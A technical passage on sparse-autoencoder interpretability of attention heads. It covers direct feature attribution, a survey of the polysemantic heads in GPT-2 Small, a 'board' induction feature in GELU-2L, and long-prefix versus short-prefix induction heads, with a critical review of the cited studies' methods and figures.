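To compare DFA with the head share, one has to summarise the contributions over many tokens. Let $c_{h,t}$ be the contribution of head $h$ to a feature at token $t$. The researchers use what they call the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}_h = \frac{\sum_t c_{h,t}^2}{\sum_k \sum_t c_{k,t}^2}$$

The name is a little misleading because the formula adds up the squared contributions and ignores how the heads' contributions vary together. Two heads that always cancel each other out would both get high scores.

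The head share and the FVE can differ because they come from different halves of the SAE. The head share depends on the decoder, which determines what the SAE reconstructs once a feature is active. DFA depends on the heads' outputs and on the encoder, which determines whether the feature is active. If two heads always write together, the encoder could detect the feature from the first head's output alone, while the decoder reconstructs both outputs. The head shares would then be about equal, but the first head would have an FVE of 100%. An encoder may also use a head's output as evidence against a feature, giving that head a large negative contribution even though its decoder slice is close to zero.

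The two measures were correlated on randomly chosen heads in GPT-2 Small, and the researchers expected them to rank features in roughly the same order. They surveyed all the heads using head shares because the FVE takes much more work to compute. But the measures agreed poorly for a few heads. For Head 8.5, the features with the highest FVE often did not have the highest head share. In GELU-2L, one head contributed substantially to a feature for questions starting with "Which" even though the head's decoder slice was small, and the researchers could not explain why.

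They therefore recommend the FVE to anyone who repeats the survey. This is sensible because the FVE is based on contributions to real activations, while the head share is only an approximation of it that takes less compute. Redoing the survey would be most useful for heads like 8.5, where the top ten features could change.

### Following a feature through earlier layers

DFA shows that a head took information from a certain position, but not how the information got there. Kissane and colleagues extended the method to earlier layers, calling it recursive direct feature attribution. This extension requires a second set of SAEs, trained on the residual stream, and one more frozen quantity. Before an attention layer reads the residual stream, LayerNorm divides each vector by a number that depends on the vector's spread. The formulas above omit this step. Once that number is fixed, the values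 are a linear function of the residual stream.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an attention feature that is active at some position $D$.
2. Compute its DFA by source position and choose an important source $S$.
3. Use a residual-stream SAE to split the vector at $S$ into features, and compute how much each contributes.
4. Choose one of these residual features and split its own pre-activation into contributions from the token embedding, the position embedding, and every earlier attention and MLP layer.
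5. If an earlier attention layer contributes, use its SAE to split that contribution into attention features.
6. Choose one of those attention features, treat $S$ as the new $D$, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is where the two kinds of SAE meet. If a residual feature has activation $g_j$ and direction $r_j$, and $\sigma_S$ is the frozen LayerNorm scale at $S$, its contribution to attention feature $i$ is

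$$g_j \sum_h A^h_{DS}\; w_{i,h}^\top W_V^h\, \frac{r_j}{\sigma_S}$$

with LayerNorm's other, linear operations counted as part of $W_V^h$.

In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-2 Small should predict "he" after the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". At the final token, a layer 10 feature that promotes "he" and "his" is active. The token "is" contributes the most to this feature (0.52), while "friend" contributes 0.31 and "Dave" only 0.11. One of the residual features at "is" activates after names. Part of its activation comes from the attention output of layer 2, where the top feature is active on tokens that follow "Dave". GPT-2 Small therefore seems to move information about "Dave" to "is" in layer 2, and from "is" to the end of the sentence in layer 10.

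This path is only a small part of the total, though. The residual feature contributes 0.06 of the 0.52 from "is", while the residual SAE's reconstruction error contributes 0.13, more than any single feature. The largest contribution to the residual feature comes from the MLP in layer 5, ahead of layer 2's attention output. The user chooses which branch to follow at each step, so the procedure can turn up an interesting path that hardly affects the model's prediction. Testing whether the path matters would require removing it and measuring how the prediction changes.

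The recursion stops whenever it reaches an MLP, because an MLP applies a non-linear function to the sum of its inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ and both inputs are 1. The output is 1, but removing either input reduces it to 0, so each appears responsible for the whole output, and no split into two additive contributions is clearly right. Attention's softmax is also non-linear, but holding the attention pattern fixed removes this non-linearity while still letting the values vary. The researchers' public tool for GPT-2 Small traces connections only between attention layers.

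Freezing the attention patterns also hides the previous-token head's role in induction features. In the standard mechanism, this head influences the induction head only through the induction head's keys, which affect only the attention weights. A recursive trace of the "Potter" feature can lead back to the position of "Potter" and to that token's embedding, but it doesn't credit the previous-token head for making the induction head attend there.

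### The top features of all 144 heads

The first large application was the survey of GPT-2 Small that produced the 90% estimate. For each head, Kissane and colleagues selected the ten features with the highest head share, and one of them looked for a common theme using the same displays as in the interpretability tests. This person mostly did not know which heads earlier researchers had studied, so agreement with known roles is a fair check on the method.

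The features became more abstract up to about layer 9. In layers 0 to 3, most responded to single tokens, pairs of tokens or short phrases. The top six features of Head 0.1, for example, were all variants of "of". The middle layers had more features for grammatical structures and concepts. Eight of the top ten features of Head 7.9, for instance, were for phrases of reasoning and justification. In the last layer, features mostly made grammatical adjustments or completed common pairs of tokens.

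The survey recovered several known types of head. All ten features of Head 4.11 matched its role as a previous-token head, and eight of the ten for Head 3.0 matched its role as a duplicate-token head. Head 6.9 was the clearest induction head, since all ten of its features were induction features. The researchers also labelled Heads 5.1, 5.5 and 7.10 as induction heads and Head 7.2 as a "non-standard" one. The features of Head 5.1 seemed to need longer matches than those of Head 5.5, which led to the experiments on prefix length.

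The paper is inconsistent about how many of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6 were identified from the features. Its overview of the layers gives two, but its list of notable heads includes all three (5.1, 5.5 and 6.9). The list is more consistent with the rest of the paper, which relies on the features of both induction heads in layer 5.

The survey covered only ten features per head, or at most 1,440 of the about 344,000 features in the 12 SAEs (0.4%). Ranking by head share also selects for features that one head writes almost alone. A feature that several heads write together may not reach the top ten for any of them, even if it is important.

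The ranking also doesn't reflect how often a feature is active. A rare feature with a share of 80% ranks above a common one with a share of 40%, although the common one may account for far more of the head's output. The FVE has the same limitation because it is also a fraction computed separately for each feature. Describing what a head does most of the time would require adding up the size of its contributions over ordinary text. The researchers noticed that some heads with known roles in predicting names showed no sign of those roles in their top ten features. They suggest that these roles may not be the heads' main jobs.

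This matters particularly for induction heads, because there can be a separate induction feature for each of many tokens, and these can easily fill the top ten places and leave out anything else the head does. When the researchers replaced the output of GELU-2L's induction head 1.6 with its average, 443 of the 450 features they had identified as induction features became inactive. Features that predict punctuation, underscores and variable names in code also became inactive, although they had failed the test for induction, which suggests that an induction head can have other roles. The ten induction features of Head 6.9 are therefore good evidence that it performs induction, but much weaker evidence that it does nothing else.

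### How many heads have a single job

The researchers sorted the heads by how closely their top ten features were related:

| Top ten features | Heads | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues variously give the proportion of polysemantic heads as "about", "over" and "at least" 90%. They count every head except the 14 in the first row, which gives 130 of 144, or 90.3%. If the eight heads with minor exceptions also count as single-purpose, the proportion falls to 84.7%. Counting only the last row gives 81.9% but leaves out the four heads with two clear groups, which are polysemantic by any definition.

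The count is given as "at least" because inspecting more features could only increase it. A single unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has a second job, but a head whose top ten features are all related might still have a second job that only the eleventh would reveal. This assumes that every feature in a head's top ten really belongs to that head and that the person inspecting the features has grouped them correctly, and neither is guaranteed.

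A head's top ten features are those with the highest share for that head, even if the shares are low. The highest share for Head 7.9 was 49%, and the researchers described the shares for Head 1.8 as very weak. Some of the unrelated features in such a list may come mostly from other heads. The SAE may also have learned a few features that don't correspond to anything in the model, which would make a single-purpose head look more varied than it is.

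Whether a head's features share a single role depends on how general a description one accepts. The ten features of Head 5.10 all respond to the topic of a passage and promote words that suit it. The researchers classified the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but they note that one could also call it a general context head with a single role.

In 2026, Luger and colleagues tried to settle such questions by examining how a head represents its inputs. They started with the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends between line breaks, parts of long words and parts of years. They collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was strongest, then plotted each set along its directions of greatest variation. All three plots separated the behaviours into clusters, which is good evidence that they are separate functions.

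Another head gave the opposite result. Earlier work had found that it selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it also attended to relevant content in dialogues and sentiment classification. The plots showed one continuous cloud, although the features differed in each case and a reader of a top-ten list might well have called the head polysemantic. The researchers then passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key matrix. The closest features afterward were for other kinds of relevant content, which had been almost at right angles to it in the residual stream, so the head treats them as nearly the same. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one job, but they are not fully convinced.

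This weakens the case for a lower bound of 90%. Features can be interchangeable to a head even when they look unrelated to people and point in unrelated directions in the residual stream. Nobody has reported this test for the 130 heads in GPT-2 Small. The survey still makes it likely that most of them do several things, since only 22 come close to a single theme, but it does not establish the percentage. Luger and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by splitting a head into several heads with one behaviour each and checking that together they reproduce the original.

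### Removing Head 10.2

Head 10.2 was the only one that Kissane and colleagues tested for two tasks without using an SAE. It copies digits in texts such as "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8" and completes shortened web addresses that end in random-looking strings. On artificial prompts for each task, replacing its output with zeros increased the loss more than doing the same to any other head in layer 10.

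This is a useful check on the features because it confirms that the head matters for both tasks, but it does not show that the head does two different things. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the general point that ablation reveals a head's importance but not its function, since removing a head disrupts all its functions at once. Both tasks involve short strings of characters that aren't ordinary words, so one broader function might contribute to both. Removing the digit features and the web-address features separately would be more informative. If each removal damaged only its own task, the evidence that the head has two separate functions would be much stronger.

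The researchers also tried to confirm the roles of other heads by searching ordinary web text for examples of each suspected behaviour, but the results were messier. Their first descriptions were often too broad. For example, they had described one behaviour as continuing sequences when it only applied to sequences of whole numbers.

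## Finding and testing features for one induced token

An SAE feature comes without a label, so any name for it is a hypothesis. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested the name "'board' is next by induction" for a feature in layer 1 of GELU-2L. They proposed it because the feature was active on repeated tokens, promoted "board" more than any other output token, and had a large decoder slice for Head 1.6, an induction head.

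The name implies that if some token A came right before "board" earlier in the text, the feature should be active when A appears again, and nowhere else.

### When the feature is active

A feature is specific if it is active only in the situation its name describes. To measure this, the researchers wrote a proxy, a simple program that marks every token where "board" induction applies, and compared the marks with the feature's activations. Strong activations fell mostly on marked tokens, but many weak ones didn't. Over a million tokens, the correlation between the activations and the marks was 0.50. Even a perfect feature would have a correlation below 1, because its activations vary in strength while each mark is only yes or no.

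Some of the apparent errors come from the proxy program, which missed looser cases of "board" induction that the researchers found among the medium activations. They expect other errors because the dictionary is too small, with about 16,000 features for a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The SAE may therefore represent something that lacks its own feature as a mixture of several others.

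Superposition is a third likely cause, and the size of the head gives a rough idea of its effect. Head 1.6 writes in 64 dimensions, and the 450 features in this dictionary that passed a test for induction lie mostly in its slice. If 450 directions of length 1 lay entirely in 64 dimensions, the root-mean-square dot product between two of them would be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{450 - 64}{64 \times 449}} \approx 0.12$$

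If the encoder vectors overlap to the same degree, another token's induction feature with a strength of 10 would typically shift the "board" feature's value by about 1.2, up or down, before the bias and the ReLU. The bias can remove some of this interference, but using it to set a higher threshold would also remove weak cases of real "board" induction.

Weak activations have less effect on the model's output. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size, "board" induction accounted for most of the total. It is therefore reasonable to name the feature after its strong activations, though it also activates weakly on many tokens that have nothing to do with "board".

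A sensitive feature is active wherever its name applies. In a million tokens, the proxy marked 68 positions where the feature was inactive. The researchers checked all 68 by hand and concluded that "board" was not a sensible prediction there, often because induction pointed more strongly to another token. In one example, a block of code connects events to functions. "Board" appears in the first line, and the following lines use the same format with "Challenge", "Offer" and other words.

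The attention weights explain why this can happen. They sum to 1, and each source token contributes in proportion to its weight. Suppose an earlier "board" contributes 4.5 when it gets 90% of the head's attention, and the feature's bias is −0.8. If other matches get most of the attention and "board" gets only 10%, it contributes 0.5, which is too little to overcome the bias, so the feature is inactive. The pattern "A board ... A" is therefore slightly too broad a description of the feature, which is active when "board" is a leading candidate by induction.

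This refinement is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the misses. Calculating sensitivity from the 68 misses also requires knowing how many positions the proxy marked in the million tokens. Sensitivity would be 32% if it had marked 100 positions and 99% if it had marked 6,800.

Features that look clear to people can have poor sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model passages where a feature was active, had it write similar ones, and counted how often the feature was active on those. They studied 1,347 features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B that had scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges who saw new passages on which a feature had stayed inactive rated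 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, so flaws in the new passages rarely explain the inactivity.

This method cuts each passage to 10 tokens on either side of the active one and drops features that usually become inactive as a result. It would probably exclude most induction features, because the earlier occurrence of the repeated token is often more than 10 tokens back. An induction feature for "board" can instead be tested by inserting "A board" into random text for many different tokens A, repeating A later, and counting how often the feature is active.

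### Ruling out broader explanations

To test whether the feature responds to induction in general or only to induction of "board", Kissane and colleagues ran the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where induction applies throughout the second half. The feature was active only at the token before the second "board". This also counts against the simpler explanation that the feature is active in any text where "board" has already occurred, because it would then have been active at many other positions after the first "board".

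The researchers also tested whether the feature is active whenever the model assigns "board" a high probability, for any reason. They wrote prompts in which "board" is the obvious next token without any repetition. One, about a student in a classroom running her fingernails on a chalkboard, ended at "chalk". The feature was inactive. When they added "with a chalkboard" after "classroom", so that induction also predicted "board", the feature became active at the final "chalk".

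The two classroom prompts differ by only a few words, so they are a good test of whether repetition matters. They don't rule out that the feature detects a repeated "chalk", but the random sequence makes that unlikely because the token before "board" there was arbitrary. Together, the results fit the proposed name better than any of these alternatives, although the tests cover only a few prompts.

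### What the feature does and what activates it

The tests so far show only when the feature is active. To test whether it affects predictions, the researchers replaced the output of layer 1 with the SAE's reconstruction, removed the "board" feature from it, and measured the change in loss. Over 10 million tokens, 82% of the total increase in loss fell on positions where "board" was the correct next token. The feature therefore mainly helps the model predict "board". The percentage doesn't measure how large the total increase was, so a feature with a tiny effect on the model could score just as high.

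Layer 1 is the last layer of GELU-2L, so its attention output can affect the logits only directly or through the MLP in the same layer. When the researchers removed the feature from the direct path only, correct "board" predictions accounted for 84% of the increase in loss. For the path through the MLP, the share was 55%, and the loss increases were smaller and less frequent. The feature evidently works mainly by raising the "board" logit directly.

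In other dictionaries, removing a comparable feature may do less. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed residual-stream features that were each tied to a single vocabulary item, and the effect varied between families of SAEs. In Llama Scope, the token returned to within a factor of two of its previous rank among the model's predictions 96% to 98% of the time. The 82% for "board" comes from one dictionary for one small model, and a dictionary trained differently might split the same function among several features.

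The researchers used direct feature attribution to find what activates the feature. This method splits the feature's value into contributions from heads and source tokens. Over 10 million tokens, Head 1.6 accounted for 94% of the squared contributions from all heads. Most of the variance came from "board" source tokens, and for activations above 5 their share was over 99.9%. Head 1.6 therefore activates the feature by copying information from an earlier "board", as the standard account of induction predicts. The lower share at weak activations fits the specificity results, since many of those activations don't involve "board" induction.

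Attribution holds the attention pattern fixed, so it cannot explain how Head 1.6 came to attend to the right "board". To investigate this, the researchers took a text containing "motherboard" and a later "mother", and changed the first "mother" to "chalk", which removed the match. They then copied individual heads' outputs between the original and altered runs and measured the feature's activation. In this single example, the activation depended on the output of Head 0.2, a previous-token head, at the first "board". In the standard mechanism, the previous-token head records that "mother" came before "board".

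### Searching for the whole family

These tests take too much work to repeat for thousands of features, so Kissane and colleagues automated a simpler version. They first selected as candidates the 586 features with a head share of at least 0.6 for Head 1.6. An equal split among the layer's eight heads would give each a share of 0.125.

They then checked each candidate on 200 texts containing B, the token it promotes most. A text counted as a success if the feature was inactive at A in the first "AB" and active at A in every later one, and a candidate passed if its success rate was above 60%. Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed (77%). Of 500 control features with a head share below 0.1 for Head 1.6, only 3 passed (0.6%).

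The contrast with the control group is strong evidence that head share can identify features related to induction. It is weaker evidence that each of the 450 features is as clean as the "board" feature, because the test checks only the tokens immediately before B. A feature that stayed active on every token after B first appeared would also pass. The definition of the pass rate is also ambiguous. The paper first requires both conditions, but then describes the rate as how often the feature is active on the later occurrences, which leaves out the first condition.

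The researchers call the search a crude proof of concept and expect many false positives and false negatives. For example, the search considered only features dominated by Head 1.6, so it can miss features from other heads, such as Head 1.4, which also shows some induction on random tokens. They suggest improving the test by using attribution to check that a feature's information comes from earlier copies of B.

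They report that the family makes up about 5% of the live features in the dictionary. About 24% of the 16,384 features are dead, which leaves roughly 12,500 live ones. The 586 candidates are 4.7% of these and the 450 that passed are 3.6%, so the 5% figure seems to include candidates that failed.

Giving every token its own induction feature would take about three times as many features as the whole GELU-2L dictionary has. Other behaviours, such as suppressing a word that has already appeared, might also need a feature per token. Kissane and colleagues warn that larger models may therefore need extremely wide SAEs.

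SAEs seem to cover the vocabulary unevenly. In residual-stream dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with 24,576 features per layer, Cho and colleagues found only 364 features that met a strict definition of being active on a single whole word. About two thirds were for words ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency. Wider dictionaries had more such features, but the number grew less than proportionally with width. These features detect the current word and do not predict the next one, so the comparison with induction is indirect, but the result suggests that doubling a dictionary might not double the number of tokens with their own induction feature.

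A wider dictionary can also make individual features less reliable. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell with width across seven SAE designs. One known cause is that a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. A very wide dictionary might have separate induction features for the "board" in "blackboard" and in "motherboard". Each would miss the other's examples, and together they would cover no more tokens than a single "board" feature.

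### Is copying one behaviour or thousands?

The need for so many features may come from the SAE's design, not from the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the OV circuit of an induction head as a copying operation. For each feature X that it reads at the source token, it writes a feature say(X), which makes the model output X. Roughly,

$$W_O^h W_V^h \approx \sum_X \text{say}(X)\; X^\top$$

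where $X$ and say(X) stand for directions in the residual stream. Every term has the same form, and the head applies the whole sum at once. An SAE feature, however, always writes the same direction. Copying "board" and copying "you" require different directions, so the SAE needs at least one feature for each.

Luger and colleagues raised this objection in May 2026. It applies to attention-output SAEs and to two newer designs, multi-token transcoders and Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), whose features also have one output direction each. All three methods split a behaviour into many features when its OV circuit is high-rank, meaning that the circuit writes in many independent directions. Luger and colleagues give copying and succession (such as continuing "15, 16" with "17") as examples, and suggest that each might be easier to understand as a single behaviour.

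A smaller dictionary wouldn't solve the problem, because no single feature can handle copying for all tokens. One direction can represent that some token is about to repeat, but it can't also specify which token. This differs from ordinary feature splitting, where a narrower SAE contains the general feature.

The split description uses weights inefficiently. The value and output matrices of Head 1.6 contain $2 \times 64 \times 512 = 65{,}536$ weights. Each feature has 512 encoder weights and 512 decoder weights, so the 450 induction features contain about 460,000. They use seven times as many weights as the two matrices but describe the copying of less than 1% of the vocabulary.

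The copying formula is compact, but it is not always the most useful description. It is the same for every text, so it cannot identify which token the head is copying in a particular sentence. A feature for "board" can identify that token, and it also allows a researcher to remove one prediction while leaving the head's other work in place, which is how the 82% figure for "board" was obtained. Even if Luger and colleagues are right about what counts as a single behaviour, the features can be useful for tracing and editing predictions.

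Some evidence also suggests that induction doesn't divide neatly into one unit per token. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, of which only a few dozen are active on a token. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists some of these heads in Pythia-160M as performing induction for "you" or "ve", and others as performing it for last names, abbreviations or Italian text. A language model wrote many of these labels, so they may be imprecise. If they are right, the broader heads can't do all the copying, because a head with one output direction can make last names more likely as a group, but other heads have to supply the particular name.

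Decomposing a model's weights gives a similar result. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split every weight matrix of GPT-2 Small into 6,144 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one. In the output matrix for Head 5.5, they found a component related to induction in general, and confirmed this with a separate test. Since the component writes only one direction, it can signal that induction is happening but can't copy arbitrary tokens. General and token-specific features can therefore coexist.

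If copying were a separate kind of behaviour with an unusually high rank, its many pieces should form unusually large groups. In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for such groups in an 18-layer model. They used multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features. Each feature has a list of weights for the heads whose attention patterns it uses. Features with similar weights have similar attention patterns, so they must differ mainly in what they move. Induction features clustered strongly, and several often had nearly identical weights.

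The researchers then sorted all the features into $k$ clusters by their head weights and repeated this for many values of $k$. Cluster sizes followed a smooth power law. The researchers had expected many small clusters for simple associations and a few large ones for induction and other copying, but they found no separate group of large clusters. They saw the same pattern with an SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers, chosen because they had the clearest induction heads. They suggest a continuum in which some induction features move a lot of information and others move little.

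This is evidence against a sharp division between copying and everything else, but it doesn't refute the objection that SAEs split copying into too many pieces. A behaviour can have a high rank without belonging to a separate class. Cluster size is also a poor measure of rank, because it counts features rather than independent directions. The 450 features in GELU-2L could form one large cluster, but the parts that Head 1.6 writes can span at most 64 dimensions. Features for unrelated tasks can also share a cluster if the same head performs those tasks. Jermyn and colleagues present the results as preliminary, comparable to work shared at a lab meeting.

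A more direct test would compare how well Head 1.6 copies tokens that have their own induction feature with how well it copies tokens that don't. If it copies both groups equally well, the division into tokens comes from the dictionary, and the copying of the second group must be captured by mixtures of other features or left in the reconstruction error. If it copies the first group much better, the features reflect a real difference in what the head does.

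## Telling long-prefix from short-prefix induction heads

Layer 5 of GPT-2 Small has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. The usual score on repeated blocks, which mostly tests long matches, gives little reason to think they do different things. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used their SAE for this layer to form a hypothesis about how the heads differ, then tested the hypothesis with four experiments that do not use an SAE.

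### Two features for the hyphen

The researchers formed the hypothesis by looking through the top ten features of each head. Feature 19293, mainly from Head 5.1, and feature 35744, mainly from Head 5.5, both predict a hyphen by induction. For each feature, the researchers took the passages where it was most active and used direct feature attribution to find the earlier token that contributed most. They then compared the text just before that earlier token with the text at the active token.

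In the top passage for feature 19293, four tokens in a row matched: a full stop, a quotation mark, "Stop" and "victim". In the top passage for feature 35744, only "center" matched. All the other top passages for feature 19293 had at least two matching tokens, while almost all the others for feature 35744 had one.

Strong activations may favour long matches in any induction head, but that bias would affect both features, so it doesn't explain the contrast. The SAE might explain it, because the way it divides the layer's output into features need not follow differences between heads. Head 5.5 also has a 22% share of feature 19293, so the feature isn't purely Head 5.1's. One would expect this mixture if both heads promote the hyphen after a long match but only Head 5.5 does so after a short one.

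### Four tests without the autoencoder

For the first test, the researchers made sequences of random tokens and varied how many tokens matched before the one that induction predicts. With one matching token, Head 5.1 had an induction score below 0.3, while Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7. With two or more, Head 5.1's score jumped above 0.7. Head 5.5's score also rose with longer matches, but much less. Because the tokens are random, familiarity with common phrases can't account for the difference.

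Attention alone doesn't show that a head affects the prediction. The second test therefore measured each head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token C. Leaving out LayerNorm, this is

$$u_C^\top\, W_O^h\, z^h$$

where $u_C$ is the vector that the model's final matrix uses to compute the logit of C. The contribution of Head 5.1 rose sharply once the prefix was long, and that of Head 5.5 stayed roughly constant. This result partly follows from the first one, since a head that copies what it attends to will contribute more when it attends more. It does confirm that Head 5.1 writes the token after a long match as well as attending to it. The measure misses any effect that passes through later layers, and GPT-2 Small has six of them after layer 5.

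The third test used a random sample of ordinary text. Heads often put most of their attention on the first position, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, when there is nothing useful to retrieve. The researchers therefore kept only the cases where a head gave more than 0.3 of its attention to some other token, and checked how many of the tokens just before it matched the latest tokens in the context. Here Head 5.1 mostly performed long-prefix induction, and Head 5.5 mostly short-prefix induction. The results were similar for a range of thresholds. One-token matches are far more common in text than longer ones, but both heads were tested on the same text.

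For the fourth test, the researchers collected real examples of long-prefix induction, "ABC ... AB", and replaced A with a random token so that only B still matched. The average induction score of Head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, whereas Head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The rest of the passage was unchanged, so its topic or style can't explain the fall. A random token might disturb any head by making the text less natural, but Head 5.5 serves as a control for that. This test provides the best evidence of the four because it changes the prefix length in real text and almost nothing else.

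The division between the two heads is less sharp in the scores than the names "long-prefix" and "short-prefix" suggest. Head 5.1 gives some attention to one-token matches in random text, and Head 5.5 gives more attention to longer matches than to short ones. The evidence also comes from two heads in one small model. The researchers repeated the first test on GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times as large, and saw signs of both kinds of head, but they present this only as a hint that the distinction is general.

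### How a head can match two tokens

In the standard mechanism, the induction head compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. To match two tokens, it needs more information in both the key and the query. In "young Harry Potter ... young Harry", the key at "Potter" has to encode that "Harry" was one token back and "young" two back. The query at the second "Harry" has to encode the current token and that "young" came just before it. Heads in earlier layers have to copy the information about preceding tokens to these positions.

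D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what such a circuit computes. In their construction, one first-layer head copies the token one position back, another copies the token two back, and so on up to $k$. A single second-layer head then adds a weight $\beta_r$ to the attention score for each matching token. After the softmax, the attention from position $t$ to position $j$ is proportional to

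$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\, [x_{t-r+1} = x_{j-r}]\Big)$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Each further match therefore multiplies the attention by a constant factor before normalisation. The BOS token competes with a fixed weight $e^\kappa$, whatever the text contains.

This rule can produce a sudden jump without any threshold. Suppose that every match is worth the same $\beta$ and that all the remaining attention goes to the BOS token. A position preceded by $m$ matching tokens then receives

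$$a(m) = \frac{e^{\beta m}}{e^{\beta m} + e^{\kappa}}$$

With $\beta = 1.7$, two values of $\kappa$ give the following attention:

| Matching tokens | $\kappa = 2.55$ | $\kappa = 0.85$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The first column resembles Head 5.1 on random tokens, and the second resembles Head 5.5. These illustrative values were chosen to resemble the reported scores, and the real heads may differ in other ways. But they show that two heads could follow the same rule and differ only in how strongly the BOS token competes for their attention. Ordinary text also contains many partial matches that compete with one another. This may be why Head 5.1 gave only 0.05 of its attention to one-token matches in the damaged passages.

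D'Angelo and colleagues found the same circuit in small transformers trained on artificial sequences of five symbols, where the next symbol depends on the previous two. The models included a standard two-layer transformer with an MLP block and LayerNorm. What the second-layer head learned depended on the data. In one task, two contexts that shared only their last symbol had unrelated continuations. When a BOS token was available, the head attended almost only to full matches and the BOS token. In another task, such contexts tended to have similar continuations, and the head also attended to partial matches, with more weight on the most recent symbol. Natural language contains both situations. A match on "the" alone barely helps predict the next token, while the first piece of a rare surname almost determines the second. A language model could therefore benefit from both kinds of matching,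 but experiments on five symbols can't show that GPT-2 learned its two heads for this reason.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for a prefix of any length, so a model does not need a separate copying head for each token it matches. The paper starts from constructions in which one head attends to several recent tokens at once and adds them up with different weights. The weights must differ because an equal mixture of "young" and "Harry" would be the same in either order. For two tokens, the weights are 1/4 for the more recent and 3/4 for the older. The later head compares two such mixtures by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for an exact match and 0.6 for the same two tokens in reverse order.

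The proof shows only what is possible, and real heads probably work differently. With these weights, the cosine is 0.9 when only the older token matches and 0.1 when only the recent token matches. The construction still works because very large attention scores leave only exact matches. A head with moderate scores would mostly give more attention to the wrong partial matches, those on only the older token, whereas Head 5.5 responds well when only the most recent token matches.

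How Head 5.1 performs long-prefix induction is still an open question because Kissane and colleagues did not analyse the QK circuits of these heads. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the inputs of an induction head, 5.8, in a model about the size of GPT-2 Small. Its keys depend on two previous-token heads, and removing both lowered its score from 0.70 to 0.01. Its queries come through the first MLP and a layer 0 head that attends to the current position, so they mainly carry information about the current token, as in short-prefix induction. A long-prefix head should also need information about the previous token in its queries. Removing the output of previous-token heads from only the queries should therefore weaken Head 5.1 on long matches and leave Head 5.5 almost unchanged.

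### Long induction in a two-layer model

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) had reported multi-token matching in a smaller model a year before the GPT-2 experiments. The two researchers who studied the GPT-2 heads didn't know of this result when they noticed long matches in their features, so they got the idea independently, from the features.

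The smaller model has two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 are its induction heads. To find out what information they use, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues listed the paths through the network that a hypothesis counts as important. They ran the model on one text but fed all the other paths through these two heads with an unrelated text, and measured how much the loss changed on each token. A hypothesis explains 100% if the loss never changes, and 0% if it does no better than feeding the unrelated text into every path through the two heads. They then extended the hypothesis in steps:

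| What the induction heads use | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| The standard mechanism only | 28.2% |
| The same token positions, read through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| A window of three tokens for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Also the attended token itself, in the keys of Head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The second step helped because several first-layer heads attend to their own position, which gives the induction heads another copy of the current token. The third step is the evidence for long-prefix induction. The researchers had noticed that Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, while other heads attend to several recent ones, particularly 0.6, which they suggested acts as a "recent tokens head". When they tested only the queries and keys, the wider window raised the explained effect from 52.5% to 59.5%, and three tokens was the shortest window that performed well.

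A gain of seven percentage points is modest, but the test averages over ordinary text, where most positions do not follow a long repeat. In Adam Scherlis's replication on another two-layer model, two-token matches had a similarly modest effect.

Kissane and colleagues contrast their result with this one, because the earlier work found long induction in both heads, while they found that the heads specialise. The contrast is weaker than it appears. The percentages above combine Heads 1.5 and 1.6, so they can't show whether one relied on longer matches more than the other. The heads in GPT-2 Small also differ only in degree, since both respond to long matches. The two results are compatible, and running the prefix-length test on Heads 1.5 and 1.6 separately would show how similar the models are.

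In the last step in the table, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allowed for a different kind of specialisation in head 1.5, which they call parroting. The head also attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur in general, regardless of what came before them. Before this step, their hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46% on tokens where copying any earlier token helps.

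### Evidence from larger models

Few published studies have repeated the comparison between Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in other language models. The closest is *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026), which surveys attention in the open model Mistral-7B. Oskin ran the model on passages from four novels and, for each of its 1,024 heads, divided the attention to each induction target by the head's average attention at the same distance. A ratio of 1 means the head has no preference for the target. The table gives the average ratio over all heads, weighted by their attention, and the ratios for four heads that copy from far back in the text.

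| | One matching token | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| Head 18.0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
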